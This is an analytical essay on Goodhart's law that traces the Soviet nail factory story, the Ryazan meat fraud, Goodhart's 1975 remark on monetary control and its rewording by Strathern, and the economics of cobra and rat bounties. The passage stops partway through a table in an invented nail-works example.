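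Other approved satire also tended to blame the person in charge. In Yefimovsky's *Everything's according to plan*, a verse for the Fighting Pencil, a group of satirists, a boss has to finish a bridge by a deadline but is short of men and concrete, so he builds it on time out of wood. Yefimovsky warns that the culprits will "go down with a splash", but doesn't explain why the deadline mattered more to the boss than the bridge.

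### A nail factory at Kuibyshev

The best lead to a real factory is a 1957 Newsweek article quoted on Skeptics Stack Exchange. It places the factory in Kuibyshev, now Samara. When the target was set by number of nails, the manager exceeded it by making only small ones. After a construction trust reported a shortage of large nails, the planners changed the target to weight, and he switched entirely to large ones. He had never made medium nails, because neither target gave him a reason to.

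The article names a city and a customer, but the quoted passage doesn't name the works or its manager, or give a date. The missing medium nails are also a little hard to believe. Soviet factories had product lists to fill as well as overall totals, so a manager who made only one size would probably have broken part of his plan. He might have gone unpunished, but people would have complained about more than one missing size.

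The cartoon's earlier date does not rule out the Newsweek article as the answer, although the contributor who dated the cartoon to 1954 argued that it did. Others in the discussion pointed out that Newsweek may have described something that happened years earlier, and that the cartoonist may have exaggerated a true story. It is just as possible that a journalist heard a joke and reported it as something that happened in a specific place.

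Local newspapers, the construction trust's letters and the ministry's plans for Kuibyshev could probably show whether the story is true, because changing the target from number to weight would have required paperwork. Nobody in the discussion reports looking for these records, so the lack of confirmation is very weak evidence against the story. No nail works with this kind of output has been identified yet.

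By the 1960s the story was being told about nail factories in general. Newsweek had described what one manager did, but Time's *Russia*, an article about the economy in 1964, reports that a nail factory tends to concentrate on the smallest sizes if planners count its nails, and makes only big ones if they weigh them. The article then jokes about a quota in roubles, under the heading "The Solid Gold Nail Factory".

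### How a gross output target worked

The rule is partly true because of how Soviet managers earned their bonuses. A gross output target was a total for the month, quarter or year, in tonnes, pieces or roubles. A manager who reached the total could earn a large bonus, but one who narrowly missed it could get no bonus.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager earns 1,000 roubles a month, plus 30% for fulfilling the plan and a further 2% for each percentage point above it. He earns 1,000 roubles at 99% of the plan, 1,300 at 100% and 1,400 at 105%. Because the step from 99% to 100% adds 300 roubles to his pay, he has a strong reason towards the end of the month to make whatever adds most quickly to the total.

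The goods that a plan target favours depend on its unit. A target in pieces favours small, simple goods, and a target in tonnes favours heavy ones. A target in roubles favours expensive materials, because the gross value of a coat includes the cost of the cloth. A clothing factory can therefore raise its output on paper by sewing the same number of coats from more expensive cloth.

The manager also had a reason not to exceed the target by much. Planners tended to base the next target on the last result, which economists call the ratchet principle. If he reached 130% of the target one year, he might have to produce that much the next year just to keep his basic bonus, so it was safer to stop at 105%.

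Managers also hoarded supplies. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed former Soviet managers for his 1957 book, observed that no strong cost, such as an interest charge, deterred them from hoarding. The Marxist writer Tony Cliff, who quotes Berliner, describes how managers asked for more materials than they needed and made their own parts, "down to the bolts and screws". Both habits protected the individual factory against shortages but made the national shortage worse.

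Berliner's witnesses had left the Soviet Union, and emigrants are often readier to criticise the country they left. But they had been managers themselves, and those who described hoarding were usually describing what they or their colleagues had done.

Managers' targets also changed often. Cliff cites a plant in Grozny that made equipment for the oil industry. In one year the authorities changed its monthly and quarterly plans ten times and its list of products 18 times. A manager there could hardly have organised production around customers' needs even if he had wanted to.

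### Heavy lamps and unassembled shoes

The closest documented parallel to the heavy nails comes from a chemical equipment factory in Tambov, a city southeast of Moscow. Planners measured its output by weight, so the factory avoided switching to better models, which were lighter. A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange found the case in *Planning Problems in the USSR*, which cites a Soviet publication of 1966.

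This is stronger evidence than the nail story because it gives the place, the product, the unit of the target and the reason for the choice, and a Russian speaker could track down its source. It is also much less dramatic, since the customers presumably received equipment that worked but was heavier and more old-fashioned than it should have been. The same book describes a general problem with rolled metal, which planners also measured by weight.

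In a more famous example, Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union from 1953 to 1964, is usually credited with complaining that factories made chandeliers heavy to meet their weight targets. If he did, that would be good evidence, since a Soviet leader had nothing to gain by inventing the problem. But confirming the quotation requires a dated text of the speech, which modern retellings often don't cite.

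Accounts differ on why the lamps were so heavy. One contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange writes that ceiling lamps and chandeliers were notorious for tearing out of the ceiling because planners measured the manufacturer's output by weight. Save My Exams' *Light Industry, Chemicals & Consumer Goods Under Khrushchev (Edexcel AS History)*, a set of British revision notes, mentions light industry's need for thin sheet steel before it describes fittings too heavy to hang on the wall. That suggests the steel mills may have been at fault, because a mill with a target in tonnes had an incentive to roll thick sheet. The lamps could then have been too heavy even if the lamp factory acted sensibly.

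Shoe factories gamed targets in other ways. Kelleher describes one that made 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes instead of a useful range of men's sizes, because smaller shoes let it get more pairs out of its leather and earn a bonus. According to a contributor to the same discussion, Meyer Kron recalled in his memoirs a factory that labelled cut but unassembled leather as complete shoes.

### The Ryazan meat affair

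Officials in Ryazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow with 1.46 million people, filed false reports on a far larger scale. Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, reconstructs the affair from party archives, including transcripts of the meetings at which officials explained what they had done. This evidence is much better than the evidence for the nail factory.

Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in meat production, which meant roughly tripling output. On 30 December 1958 the Ryazan party conference pledged 75,000 tonnes of meat for the coming year, about one and a half times the region's plan of 51,000. Aleksei Larionov, the regional party leader, phoned Khrushchev to tell him. Three days later a senior agricultural official arrived from Moscow and asked, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000 tonnes instead, about three times the plan. Larionov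 agreed, and Pravda printed the pledge on its front page on 9 January.

The Ryazan region had reported 48,400 tonnes the year before. It declared the first plan complete almost two months late. On 1 October it was still 25,000 tonnes short of the second plan, but it then reported another 26,300 tonnes in ten days. By that time it didn't have enough cattle to meet a third plan.

At a Kremlin reception on 16 October, Khrushchev apparently told the region's leaders to admit it honestly if they were going to fall a little short. The source is a speech in which Averky Aristov, a senior party official, later reminded them of the remark (Aristov, 1961, *Выступление заместителя председателя Бюро ЦК КПСС по РСФСР А.Б. Аристова*). Aristov was not neutral, since he was defending Khrushchev's reputation, but he also said that newspapers had printed the remark, and his audience would have known if they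 hadn't.

Larionov pressed on and set up a "meat commission" to collect livestock from farms and private citizens. Its members telephoned district party secretaries at night. One regional official said they would call at 11 p.m. and demand 600 tonnes by nine the next morning. On 16 December Ryazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tonnes, and the national press celebrated. One district secretary remembered the seizures continuing until 22 December, six days after the announcement.

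Larionov became a Hero of Socialist Labour and with the title received the Order of Lenin, the same decoration that Roberts remembered the manager being given for his giant nail.

Gorlizki gives figures for the meat Ryazan really produced and for three kinds of deception. These figures add up to almost all of the 150,000 tonnes.

| What Ryazan counted | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Meat from the region's own production | about 60,000 |
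| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere | 39,500 |
| Cattle supposedly left on farms to fatten | 31,200 |
| Sales that existed only on paper | 16,800 |
| Total | about 147,500 |

The purchases were legal. Agents bought meat in neighbouring regions and in Moscow's shops, then delivered it to the state as Ryazan's own. This cost 237 million roubles, or 6,000 roubles a tonne. The head of the regional government admitted in May 1960 that the purchases had added nothing to the country's food supply.

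Ryazan's fattening scheme was an abuse of a rule of August 1959. If cattle were too thin for slaughter, a region could weigh them, count that weight towards the year's plan and keep them on the farm to fatten. Ryazan had permission for 10,000 tonnes and claimed more than three times as much. Investigators found that it had counted some animals twice and invented others.

The paper sales depended on another rule, which let a region keep half of its above-plan meat for local people. The state's purchasing agency was supposed to pass this meat to consumer cooperatives to sell in village shops. Instead, the cooperatives sold it back to the farms, which delivered it to the state again as new meat. Farms could keep redelivering the same tonne indefinitely, even if it existed only on paper. Aristov told the regional party that nobody in the villages had bought a single kilogram. In Sasovo, the worst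 district, these sales made up 2,129 of the 10,090 tonnes delivered, or about a fifth.

Gorlizki thinks 16,800 tonnes is probably too low for the paper sales. If he is right, one of the other figures is probably too high, or the categories overlap, because the four figures already add up to nearly the full amount. He also describes the real production as "barely a third" of the total announced, although 60,000 is two-fifths of 150,000.

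Frauds of this kind need many helpers, because farms, cooperatives, purchasing offices and accountants must all keep matching records. Some of those who saw the records objected. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district purchasing office, wrote to Khrushchev about the papers going back and forth and asked, "Where is the meat?" The district party secretary called a meeting of 43 people, where 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a moral degenerate. The secretary also collected more than 60 signatures from local dignitaries denying Evtiukhin's claims, and Evtiukhin backed down.

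Inspectors had more success with the receipts. According to Aristov, they noticed that a meat-packing plant had issued a suspiciously large number of receipts in one day, and took one to the chairman of the farm named on it. He said he had delivered no meat and did not know where the receipt came from. When inspections seemed likely to go further, Ryazan's leaders phoned Moscow or travelled there to stop them.

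Larionov had promised 200,000 tonnes for 1960. He was drinking heavily, and by the summer he could no longer suppress the leaks. He killed himself on 22 September 1960, the day before his dismissal. The campaign had left the region's collective farms with almost 350 million roubles of debt and led to the slaughter of hundreds of thousands of cattle.

No one in Ryazan faced criminal charges, but the leading officials lost their jobs and their party membership. Khrushchev approved investigations in other regions, and these set off the largest purge of regional party leaders since Stalin's death. Aristov was among the senior figures in Moscow who lost their posts. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, they cited Ryazan as an example of his recklessness.

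Even the official confession contained a false figure. In January 1961 Aristov told the regional party that Ryazan had honestly met two plans, totalling 102,000 tonnes, and had faked only the third. But Gorlizki shows that investigators had already traced about 40,000 of the 102,000 tonnes to purchases. Dmitry Polyansky, a member of the party's top leadership, had told a closed meeting the previous month that there was "no second plan, let alone a third".

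Aristov's totals are also inconsistent. He said that the state had received 168,000 tonnes over 1959 and the first eleven months of 1960, then immediately gave the figure as 163,000. The two amounts he added, 102,000 and 60,000, come to 162,000.

Ryazan's 60,000 tonnes counted as a disgrace only because the region had pledged to triple its output. Without the pledge, the result might have looked like a success, since it was 18% above the original plan and 24% above the figure reported for 1958. The comparison with 1958 isn't entirely fair, because that figure may also contain some fraud, and farms were slaughtering animals they needed for later years. But output apparently did rise.

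Gorlizki attributes what happened to relationships that Larionov had built up over a decade, and to smaller frauds with milk that the same officials had got away with earlier in the 1950s. Bonuses are not the main explanation. District secretaries were afraid of Larionov, and a joke went round about the hooks in his office ceiling from which he and his colleagues would hang if the region missed its target. But Gorlizki argues that fear and political enthusiasm weren't enough, because so many people took serious risks to protect one another.

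To support this, he compares Ryazan with Kirov, a similar region whose leader also bullied his subordinates and wanted the region to lead the country in meat. Officials in Kirov had weaker personal ties and cheated much less. Two regions are too few to prove the explanation, but the comparison suggests that an impossible target does not automatically lead to fraud on this scale.

Ryazan's neighbour Tula also cheated. Kometchikov, in *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»*, describes how its leaders pursued "big meat" in the same two years. The national campaign failed too. Time's *communism the breadline society* reports a later speech in which Khrushchev admitted that the country did not have enough food. It had produced less in the previous year than in 1958, with 12 million more people to feed.

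### Whether the nail factory was typical

The Ryazan case is a reason to doubt that managers commonly filled their warehouses with useless nails. Making an unwanted nail uses steel, labour and machine time, whereas a false receipt takes almost no resources. A manager who was prepared to cheat could have reported nails he hadn't made, as Kron's factory did with its shoes.

But a false receipt is also riskier, because it needs accomplices and an inspector can check it against the goods. Making nails heavier than builders would like is not a crime. The people in Ryazan seem to have reasoned similarly, since the legal purchases account for more tonnes than either of the other two methods. Some factories with weight targets therefore quite likely made too many heavy nails, and the Tambov case shows that at least one manufacturer of another product preferred heavier goods for this reason.

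This does not describe Soviet industry in general. Artemov and Vodichev (2024) write in *Economic Strategies in the "Khrushchev Decade"* that the Soviet economy grew faster than those of the United States and Britain in this period, and that people gained better access to housing, appliances and other manufactured goods. The growth figures may be partly due to inflated reports, but people did move into the new housing, which could not have been built without usable nails.

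The single giant nail is a joke, and the Kuibyshev factory is unconfirmed. A more typical nail factory probably made too many of whichever size helped most with its target, but still made at least some of the other sizes because of its product list and complaints from builders.

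## Who wrote the standard wording of Goodhart's law

The maxim people attach to the nail factory is much easier to trace than the factory itself, because the writers who reworded it did so in print. The British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) wrote "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *Audit in the British University system*. A year earlier, Keith Hoskin (1996) had put the same idea less neatly in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* and called it Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart (1975) had made a narrower remark about economic statistics in *Problems of monetary management*.

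| Writer | Wording | Subject of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart, 1975 | "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" | British monetary policy |
| Hoskin, 1996 | "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" | The history of accountability |
| Strathern, 1997 | "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" | Audit in British universities |

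Strathern did not put her sentence in quotation marks. She followed it with an example about exam results, then noted that Hoskin describes this as Goodhart's law. So she took the name and the idea from Hoskin, but the wording is hers.

Hoskin's chapter is the earliest known source for a version about measures and targets, but he may not have been the first to apply the law to measures in general. He wrote that it was already "becoming recognized" as one of the overriding laws of the time, which suggests that other people were using it broadly before 1996.

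### The British experiment with monetary control

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 and found that hardly anyone else there had followed recent monetary theory. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. Economists estimate this demand with an equation that predicts how much money people and firms will hold, given incomes and interest rates. If the equation is reliable, a central bank can also use it in reverse, to infer from the total amount of money what is happening to spending, and change interest rates accordingly.

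Suppose people and firms always hold £30 of money for every £100 of national income (these figures are invented). When income is £50 billion, they hold £15 billion. If the total then rises to £16.5 billion, the central bank can infer that income has risen to £55 billion and decide whether to slow the economy down.

In 1970 the Bank published results suggesting that the relationship was quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for broad money (£M3), which also includes deposits that earn interest. It used this research as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending, in force almost continuously since 1939. If people's demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could rely on interest rates alone. It published the new policy, Competition and Credit Control, on 14 May 1971.

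Broad money then grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, even though the authorities raised interest rates to 13% in the autumn of 1973. Goodhart's equation had failed within a couple of years. *Financial deregulation in the early 1970s*, a set of lecture slides, calls the Bank's equations "spectacularly wrong in 1972" and says they fuelled the growth in money. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984), a reprint of the 1975 paper, opens by describing the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

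Goodhart thought that much of the explanation was the banks' response to the reform. Once they were free to compete, they offered much better interest rates on large deposits. In the invented example, firms might respond by selling £1.5 billion of government securities to the banks and leaving the proceeds on deposit. The money total would rise to £16.5 billion, as it did before, but income would still be £50 billion. A central bank that relied on the old relationship would wrongly conclude that the economy was booming.

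Competition became so strong that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. If a company borrowed £1 million at 12% and deposited it at 12.5%, it would earn £5,000 a year. Bank lending and broad money would both rise by £1 million without anyone buying anything.

At the end of 1973 the authorities brought back a form of direct control, which a colleague of Goodhart's named the "corset". It limited how fast banks could increase their interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart, who had helped to devise it and so was not a neutral judge, writes that it worked rather well at first and that the growth of broad money slowed quickly. The corset lasted until June 1980.

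### A joke about a pattern

By 1975 equations like Goodhart's had broken down in most developed countries. He noticed that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the money total the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. When the Reserve Bank of Australia invited him to a conference in Sydney that year, he turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote".

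Goodhart did not originally intend the law as a serious theory. Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces a first-person account in which he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on "just some limited empirical observation". The account is probably an encyclopedia entry, since Goodhart wrote the entry *Goodhart's law* (2025) in a reference work on central banking. Radix UK's *Big data* reports that Goodhart told its author he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

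Goodhart does think the joke makes a valid point. According to the memoir, the law has a "serious analytical side", and in the first-person account he writes that it contains the core of the Lucas critique. This is the American economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when a government changes its policy, so relationships estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. Goodhart considers his law rather more general than Lucas's critique.

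Writers cite two different Goodhart papers for the line. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* traces it to "Problems of Monetary Management". Young (2025), in *Goodharts law or duck shoving*, lists "Monetary Relationships", from 1975. Goodhart directs readers to page 96 of his 1984 collection, *Monetary Theory and Practice*.

In the encyclopedia account, central banks tended to choose the money total that had been most closely related to incomes. Goodhart claims that the chosen totals then did worse than the others, although he gives no count of countries. Part of a good record is usually luck, so the total with the best record would probably have done worse afterwards even if nobody had tried to control it. But luck alone would only have brought it back towards the average, and would not explain a fall below the others.

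The British case also fits this account imperfectly. According to the memoir, the Bank's equations for narrow and broad money both looked stable, and the Bank preferred broad money largely because officials could analyse its growth in terms of bank lending. The equation for narrow money kept working after 1971. This supports Goodhart's explanation, because the new competition was for interest-bearing deposits, which belong to broad money. But if that explanation is right, the equation for broad money would have broken down whichever total the Bank had preferred.

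The memoir's phrase, "preferred monetary indicator", fits the dates better than the encyclopedia account's description of the failed totals as targets. British banks were competing for customers when broad money surged in 1972. They had no official growth figure to hit and nothing to gain by making the total look good, so it was not a target in the modern sense. West Germany began to publish monetary targets only in late 1974, and the United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975.

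Critics offered a simpler explanation, that the Bank's lax policy had let too much money into the economy. Goodhart agrees that policy was far too weak. British monetarists, who believed that growth in the money supply drives inflation, thought the episode proved them right, because inflation rose after broad money surged and fell after its growth slowed. The relationship between money and current incomes had broken down, but many economists still thought that broad money predicted inflation well.

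Later experience fit the joke better. By the late 1970s all seven of the largest Western economies had monetary targets, according to Argy, Brennan and Stevens in a study for the Reserve Bank of Australia. Most countries that adopted targets later switched to a different measure of the money supply, and two abandoned targets. Inflation fell in most of these countries, but it is unclear how much the targets contributed.

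### Earlier cases at the Bank of England

Goodhart and his colleagues had seen people work round monetary controls well before 1975. In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) describes internal papers from 1969 and gives their dates and file numbers, so his account of that period doesn't depend only on memory.

One problem with the authorities' limits on bank lending was the overdraft. Banks had already promised many customers that they could borrow up to an agreed amount whenever they liked. Customers who expected tighter limits had a reason to borrow at once, before the bank withdrew the offer, and that reason grew stronger as the authorities put more pressure on lending. This resembles the cobra story more closely than the events of 1972 do, because the control could increase the lending it was meant to limit. But it worked through a threat of restriction instead of a payment,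 and Goodhart gives no estimate of how much extra borrowing it caused.

Another control was a rule about liquid assets, which are assets a bank can quickly turn into cash. Officials thought they could restrain lending by making these assets scarce. But some commercial bills (short-term IOUs issued by companies) also counted as liquid, so banks could create more liquid assets by encouraging customers to borrow through bills instead of ordinary loans. The ratio of liquid assets would then look healthy even though the banks were lending as much as before.

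In a note of 20 October 1969, Goodhart recommended keeping a cap on the interest rates banks could offer on deposits. He thought the cap was essential to stop banks bidding rates up against each other, particularly if politicians were unwilling to let interest rates rise. The bidding of 1972 and 1973 was close to what he had feared. His law therefore drew on more experience than the word "throwaway" suggests, even if he had not worked it into a theory.

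### What the rewording changed

Goodhart wrote about a relationship between variables. In his example, the Bank could count the money accurately but could no longer tell from the count what people were earning and spending. Strathern and Hoskin wrote about measures of any kind, including those for which nobody had estimated a statistical relationship. Young gives a typical example from surgery. A hospital department has to treat patients within six months, so when the time is nearly up it sends them back to a specialist for reassessment, which restarts the six months. The department's figures look excellent even though the patients are still waiting for their operations.

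Strathern's own example involves no cheating. She observed that the more students are expected to get a 2.1 (the second-highest class of British degree), the less a 2.1 distinguishes between them. An employer who requires that grade rules out 60 of every 100 graduates if 40 reach it, but only 15 if 85 do. This would happen even if every student had learned more, in which case the target would have worked. The grade becomes less useful for ranking graduates, but it may be as good as ever for checking whether they know the subject.

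The rewording also replaced control with targets. A central bank can rely on a statistic without announcing it or rewarding anyone for it, and the customers whose behaviour makes the statistic unreliable may never have heard of it. With a target, someone is usually responsible for meeting it and can get into trouble for missing it. This suited Hoskin, who was writing about how modern institutions hold people to account, and Strathern, whose article, with a full title beginning *‘Improving ratings’*, is about the spread of official performance checks that people were calling the "audit explosion".

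Goodhart later accepted this wider use and added to it. In the encyclopedia account, he notes that authorities want to show they have met their targets, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. The Soviet officials who celebrated Ryazan's meat deliveries would fit this description well, but it does not explain why the British money equation failed.

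The third change turned a tendency into a certainty. Goodhart wrote that a regularity "will tend to collapse", which allows for exceptions. In Strathern's wording, a measure that becomes a target always stops being good, so one exception would refute it. A school with an attendance target, for example, may still learn quite accurately who is absent by taking its own register every morning.

Goodhart himself made this change, as did people who borrowed the law. In his 1997 memoir, he restated it without the word "tend", writing that when a government relies on a regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". In a later abstract, Goodhart (2006) returned to the cautious wording of 1975. He may not have thought the difference mattered in a joke.

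Some explanations broaden the law further. Parker's glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*, defines it as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician, compares it on a web page to the uncertainty principle in physics, on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it. But people have no reason to react to a measure that nobody uses. Broad money became unreliable because British banks changed their behaviour when the Bank changed the rules under which they competed, not because somebody counted it.

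### Correct and incorrect credits

Strathern's sentence can reasonably be called "Goodhart's law", but it is wrong to claim that Goodhart wrote or said it. Laws often carry the name of someone who stated them differently, and Goodhart writes that Strathern "restated the same concept". He doesn't seem to have followed the rewording closely, since he cites Wikipedia for Hoskin's part in it.

*Elephant in the Room* wrongly attributes the sentence to Goodhart. The mistake is understandable, since a reader who sees the sentence under the heading "Goodhart's law" would naturally assume that he wrote it.

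A subtler version is to credit Goodhart with the idea instead of the words. Kay (2012), in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, writes that Goodhart suggested that any measure adopted as a target loses the information that made it relevant. Kay, an economist writing about banks, is close to the original subject, and his summary of what the law has come to mean is reasonable, but it is too broad as an account of what Goodhart suggested in 1975.

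Other writers on AI cite the law correctly. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* credits Strathern with the standard wording. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote the 1975 wording accurately before they set out several formal variants of the law. They add that people have interpreted the law so widely that the term's meaning may no longer be clear.

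The correct attribution has long been easy to find. McIntyre's page, last updated in October 2001, already credited the shorter version to Strathern "following Hoskin". Two years later K. Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen published a history of the law in a book of essays in Goodhart's honour. Goodhart remarks that their chapter "dignified" the law. Internal Auditor's *Hidden goals* avoids the problem by treating "Strathern's law" as a separate law, but few others use that name. "Goodhart's law, in Strathern's wording" would be clearer and only a few words longer.

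The misattribution matters most when a writer relies on Goodhart's authority. He was a senior adviser at a central bank, so the standard wording can sound like a finding from monetary economics that applies to every kind of measure. His remark in Sydney was a joke about a pattern in a few countries' statistics. Support for the general claim has to come from examples such as Strathern's exam grades and Young's waiting list, and from documented payments such as the Russian carbon credits.

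### Campbell's law and the question of priority

The American social psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law at about the same time. Education Week (2018) quotes it in full. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

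The article illustrates this with police officers. If a department judges its officers by how many traffic tickets they write, some will give tickets to drivers who don't deserve them. The number of tickets becomes a poor guide to how well the officers are working, and the policing itself gets worse. If the department rewards officers for writing fewer tickets, they may ignore dangerous driving.

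Education Week then gives Strathern's sentence as a plain version of Campbell's law, but she wrote only that the measure stops being good, while Campbell warned that the activity behind the measure also suffers. The nail factory story includes that damage, since customers couldn't get the nails they needed, so it is about bad planning and not just bad statistics. Campbell's wording is also more cautious in one respect, because he described pressures that grow as people rely more on an indicator, without a point at which it suddenly fails.

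Chan makes roughly the same distinction in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, where Goodhart's law is about the value of a measure and Campbell's is about the social pressure and corruption that a measure causes. The post quotes Cat Hicks's opinion that people in the technology industry who mention Goodhart's law mostly mean Campbell's. This is probably true of many other people too. But Chan takes Strathern's sentence as the text of Goodhart's law, so the post is really comparing Strathern with Campbell. Goodhart's 1975 remark is further from Campbell's law than Strathern's sentence is, because it doesn't mention corruption or require anyone to behave badly.

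Whether Campbell or Goodhart came first depends on which of Campbell's texts counts. Education Week dates Campbell's law to 1976, a year after Goodhart's conference paper. But Jeff Rodamar argued in the statistics magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell has priority, because versions of his law go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that Campbell "arguably" has priority. Manheim is more definite in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), writing that first Campbell and then Goodhart noted the problem independently.

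Campbell was clearly first with the broader idea if a 1969 text contains the whole argument. The case is weaker if the text gives only a general warning that officials may manipulate figures, because many people must have noticed that before either man. Jerome Ravetz, for instance, discussed in a 1971 book how skilled people can meet the formal requirements of a task while serving their own goals. Even a complete statement by Campbell in 1969 would not have anticipated Goodhart's specific observation about money equations, because those equations had not yet failed.

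## Which mechanism each story illustrates

People game payments in different ways, and a rule that stops one way may not stop another. Yet writers often tell the cobra, rat and nail stories together, as if they all showed the same law.

Cobra breeders and rat farmers produce more of what they are paid to destroy, as did the Russian chemical plants that made extra waste gas in order to burn it. Their proof is genuine, because the snakes are dead and the gas has been burned. The payment fails because its designers assumed it would not increase the supply.

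Someone who cuts off a rat's tail and lets the rat go can present proof of a kill without killing the rat. Officials in Ryazan did the same kind of thing with receipts for meat that did not exist. People can game a measure this way without breeding extra rats or cattle.

The nail factory in the story makes real nails and counts them honestly. It meets a target for one quantity by sacrificing qualities the target doesn't measure, such as whether the nails are usable. Von Koenigswald's collectors did something similar. Every piece of skull they sold him was genuine, but he had offered to pay no more for large pieces than for small ones.

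The remedies differ too. If Hanoi had paid only for whole dead rats, nobody could have claimed the bounty for a live one, but the rat farms would have continued. Requiring proof that a rat was wild would have stopped the farms but not the tail-cutters, because their rats were wild. Neither rule would address the shortage of medium nails in the Soviet story.

People can game a single target in more than one way. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study by Bevan and Hood of waiting-time targets in English emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled planned operations to free staff for the emergency room, which is the nail factory's method. Others put stretchers in hallways and called them beds, which is closer to handing in a rat's tail without killing the rat. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four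 hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they were seen in that time.

In Goodhart's own case, a relationship between money and incomes broke down, and stricter checks on the money figures would not have restored it. The case differs from the other stories because it involved no bounty, false proof or quota.

### When breeding pays

Breeding an animal for a bounty is profitable only if

bounty × surviving young > cost of raising the young + cost of keeping the mother

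Dividing the cost by the number of young gives the lowest bounty per animal at which a breeder breaks even. In this illustration, keeping any animal costs one unit a week, so a mother costs 52 units a year. The illustration also treats the breeder's labour as free and has all the young survive.

According to *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet*, wild rats mature at about 11 weeks and have three to five litters a year of seven or eight pups each, so 30 pups a year is a reasonable estimate. Each pup costs 11 units to raise plus a thirtieth of the mother's annual keep, or 12.7 in total.

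Cobras grow much more slowly. An Indian cobra usually lays between 10 and 30 eggs, so the illustration assumes one clutch of 20 a year. The nearest figure for the time to full size comes from a related species, the Egyptian cobra, whose females mature after two to three years, according to *Unique features of myogenesis in Egyptian cobra*. If a young cobra takes two and a half years to reach full size, it costs 130 units to raise, plus a twentieth of the mother's keep.

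| Break-even bounty per animal (units) | Rat | Cobra |
|---|---|---|
| Payer accepts only full-grown animals | 12.7 | 132.6 |
| Payer accepts newborns or hatchlings | 1.7 | 2.6 |

A breeder of full-grown cobras therefore needs a bounty about ten times as high as a rat farmer does. The number of young matters much less than how long they take to grow. *A Two-Year Ecological Study of Norway Rats* estimated that mature females in a Brazilian slum produced 79 viable offspring a year, but using that figure lowers the rat farmer's break-even point only from 12.7 to 11.7.

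A cobra breeder avoids most of the costs if the reward office accepts hatchlings. Bengal paid two annas a snake, roughly a day's wage. At that rate, a breeder of full-grown cobras would have broken even only if keeping each snake cost less than 1/133 of a day's wage a week. A breeder who could hand in hatchlings could have spent more than a third of a day's wage a week on the mother and still broken even.

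So Fayrer was probably right about cobras raised to full size. A breeder couldn't have saved money by starving the young, because they have to eat to grow. Deaths would have added to the cost. If half the young cobras had died just before they were big enough to sell, the break-even bounty would have doubled.

A government could have prevented most breeding by paying only for full-grown snakes. But hatchling cobras are already venomous, so the government would also have stopped paying people to kill dangerous young snakes in the wild.

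Growing times also limit what breeders could have achieved in the historical schemes. Madras began paying by March 1872 and cut its reward in May 1873, too soon for anyone to have raised a cobra from egg to maturity. In Hanoi, a rat farmer who started on the first day needed about 14 weeks, three for the pregnancy and 11 for the pups to mature, and the whole scheme lasted only three or four months. The farms Vann describes probably sold the tails of young rats, or were partly pens for captured rats.

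Modern farms show that people will breed venomous snakes if the price is high enough. BPSG's *Commercial Production of Snakes in Viet Nam and China* describes farms that produce cobras for meat and traditional medicine, although it notes doubts about whether farms that breed their own stock are economically viable. VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site, reports that one king cobra breeder keeps about 1,000 snakes in small brick-walled cages with secure doors. People in the breeder's village now feed their snakes newly hatched chickens because toads have become expensive. Phipson had never heard of cobras breeding in captivity, but that reflected the limits of what people had tried by 1887.

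### A nail works with one target and with two

Suppose a nail works has 3,000 kg of steel and 300 hours of labour a week, and packs its nails in boxes of 1,000. All the figures are invented.

| Size | Steel per box | Labour per box |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 kg | 1 hour |
| Medium | 10 kg | 2 hours |
| Large | 30 kg | 3 hours |

Customers need 100 boxes of small nails, 70 of medium and 20 of large. The factory can make exactly these amounts, using all 300 hours and half the steel.

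If planners set a target for the number of nails, the manager makes the most nails per hour of labour by making small ones, so he produces 300 boxes of them, using only 600 kg of steel. If the target is weight, an hour of labour produces 10 kg of large nails, 5 kg of medium or 2 kg of small, so he makes 100 boxes of large nails and uses all the steel.

Suppose the planners set both targets at exactly the 190 boxes and 1,500 kg that customers need. Neither extreme plan meets both targets, because 300 boxes of small nails are too light and 100 boxes of large ones are too few. But the manager can replace the 70 boxes of medium nails with 50 more boxes of small nails and 20 more of large ones. These 70 boxes also weigh 700 kg, but they take 110 hours to make instead of 140.

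| Plan | Small | Medium | Large | Boxes | Weight | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What customers need | 100 | 70 | 20 | 190 | 1,500 kg | 300 |
| Best for a count target | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 600 kg | 300 |
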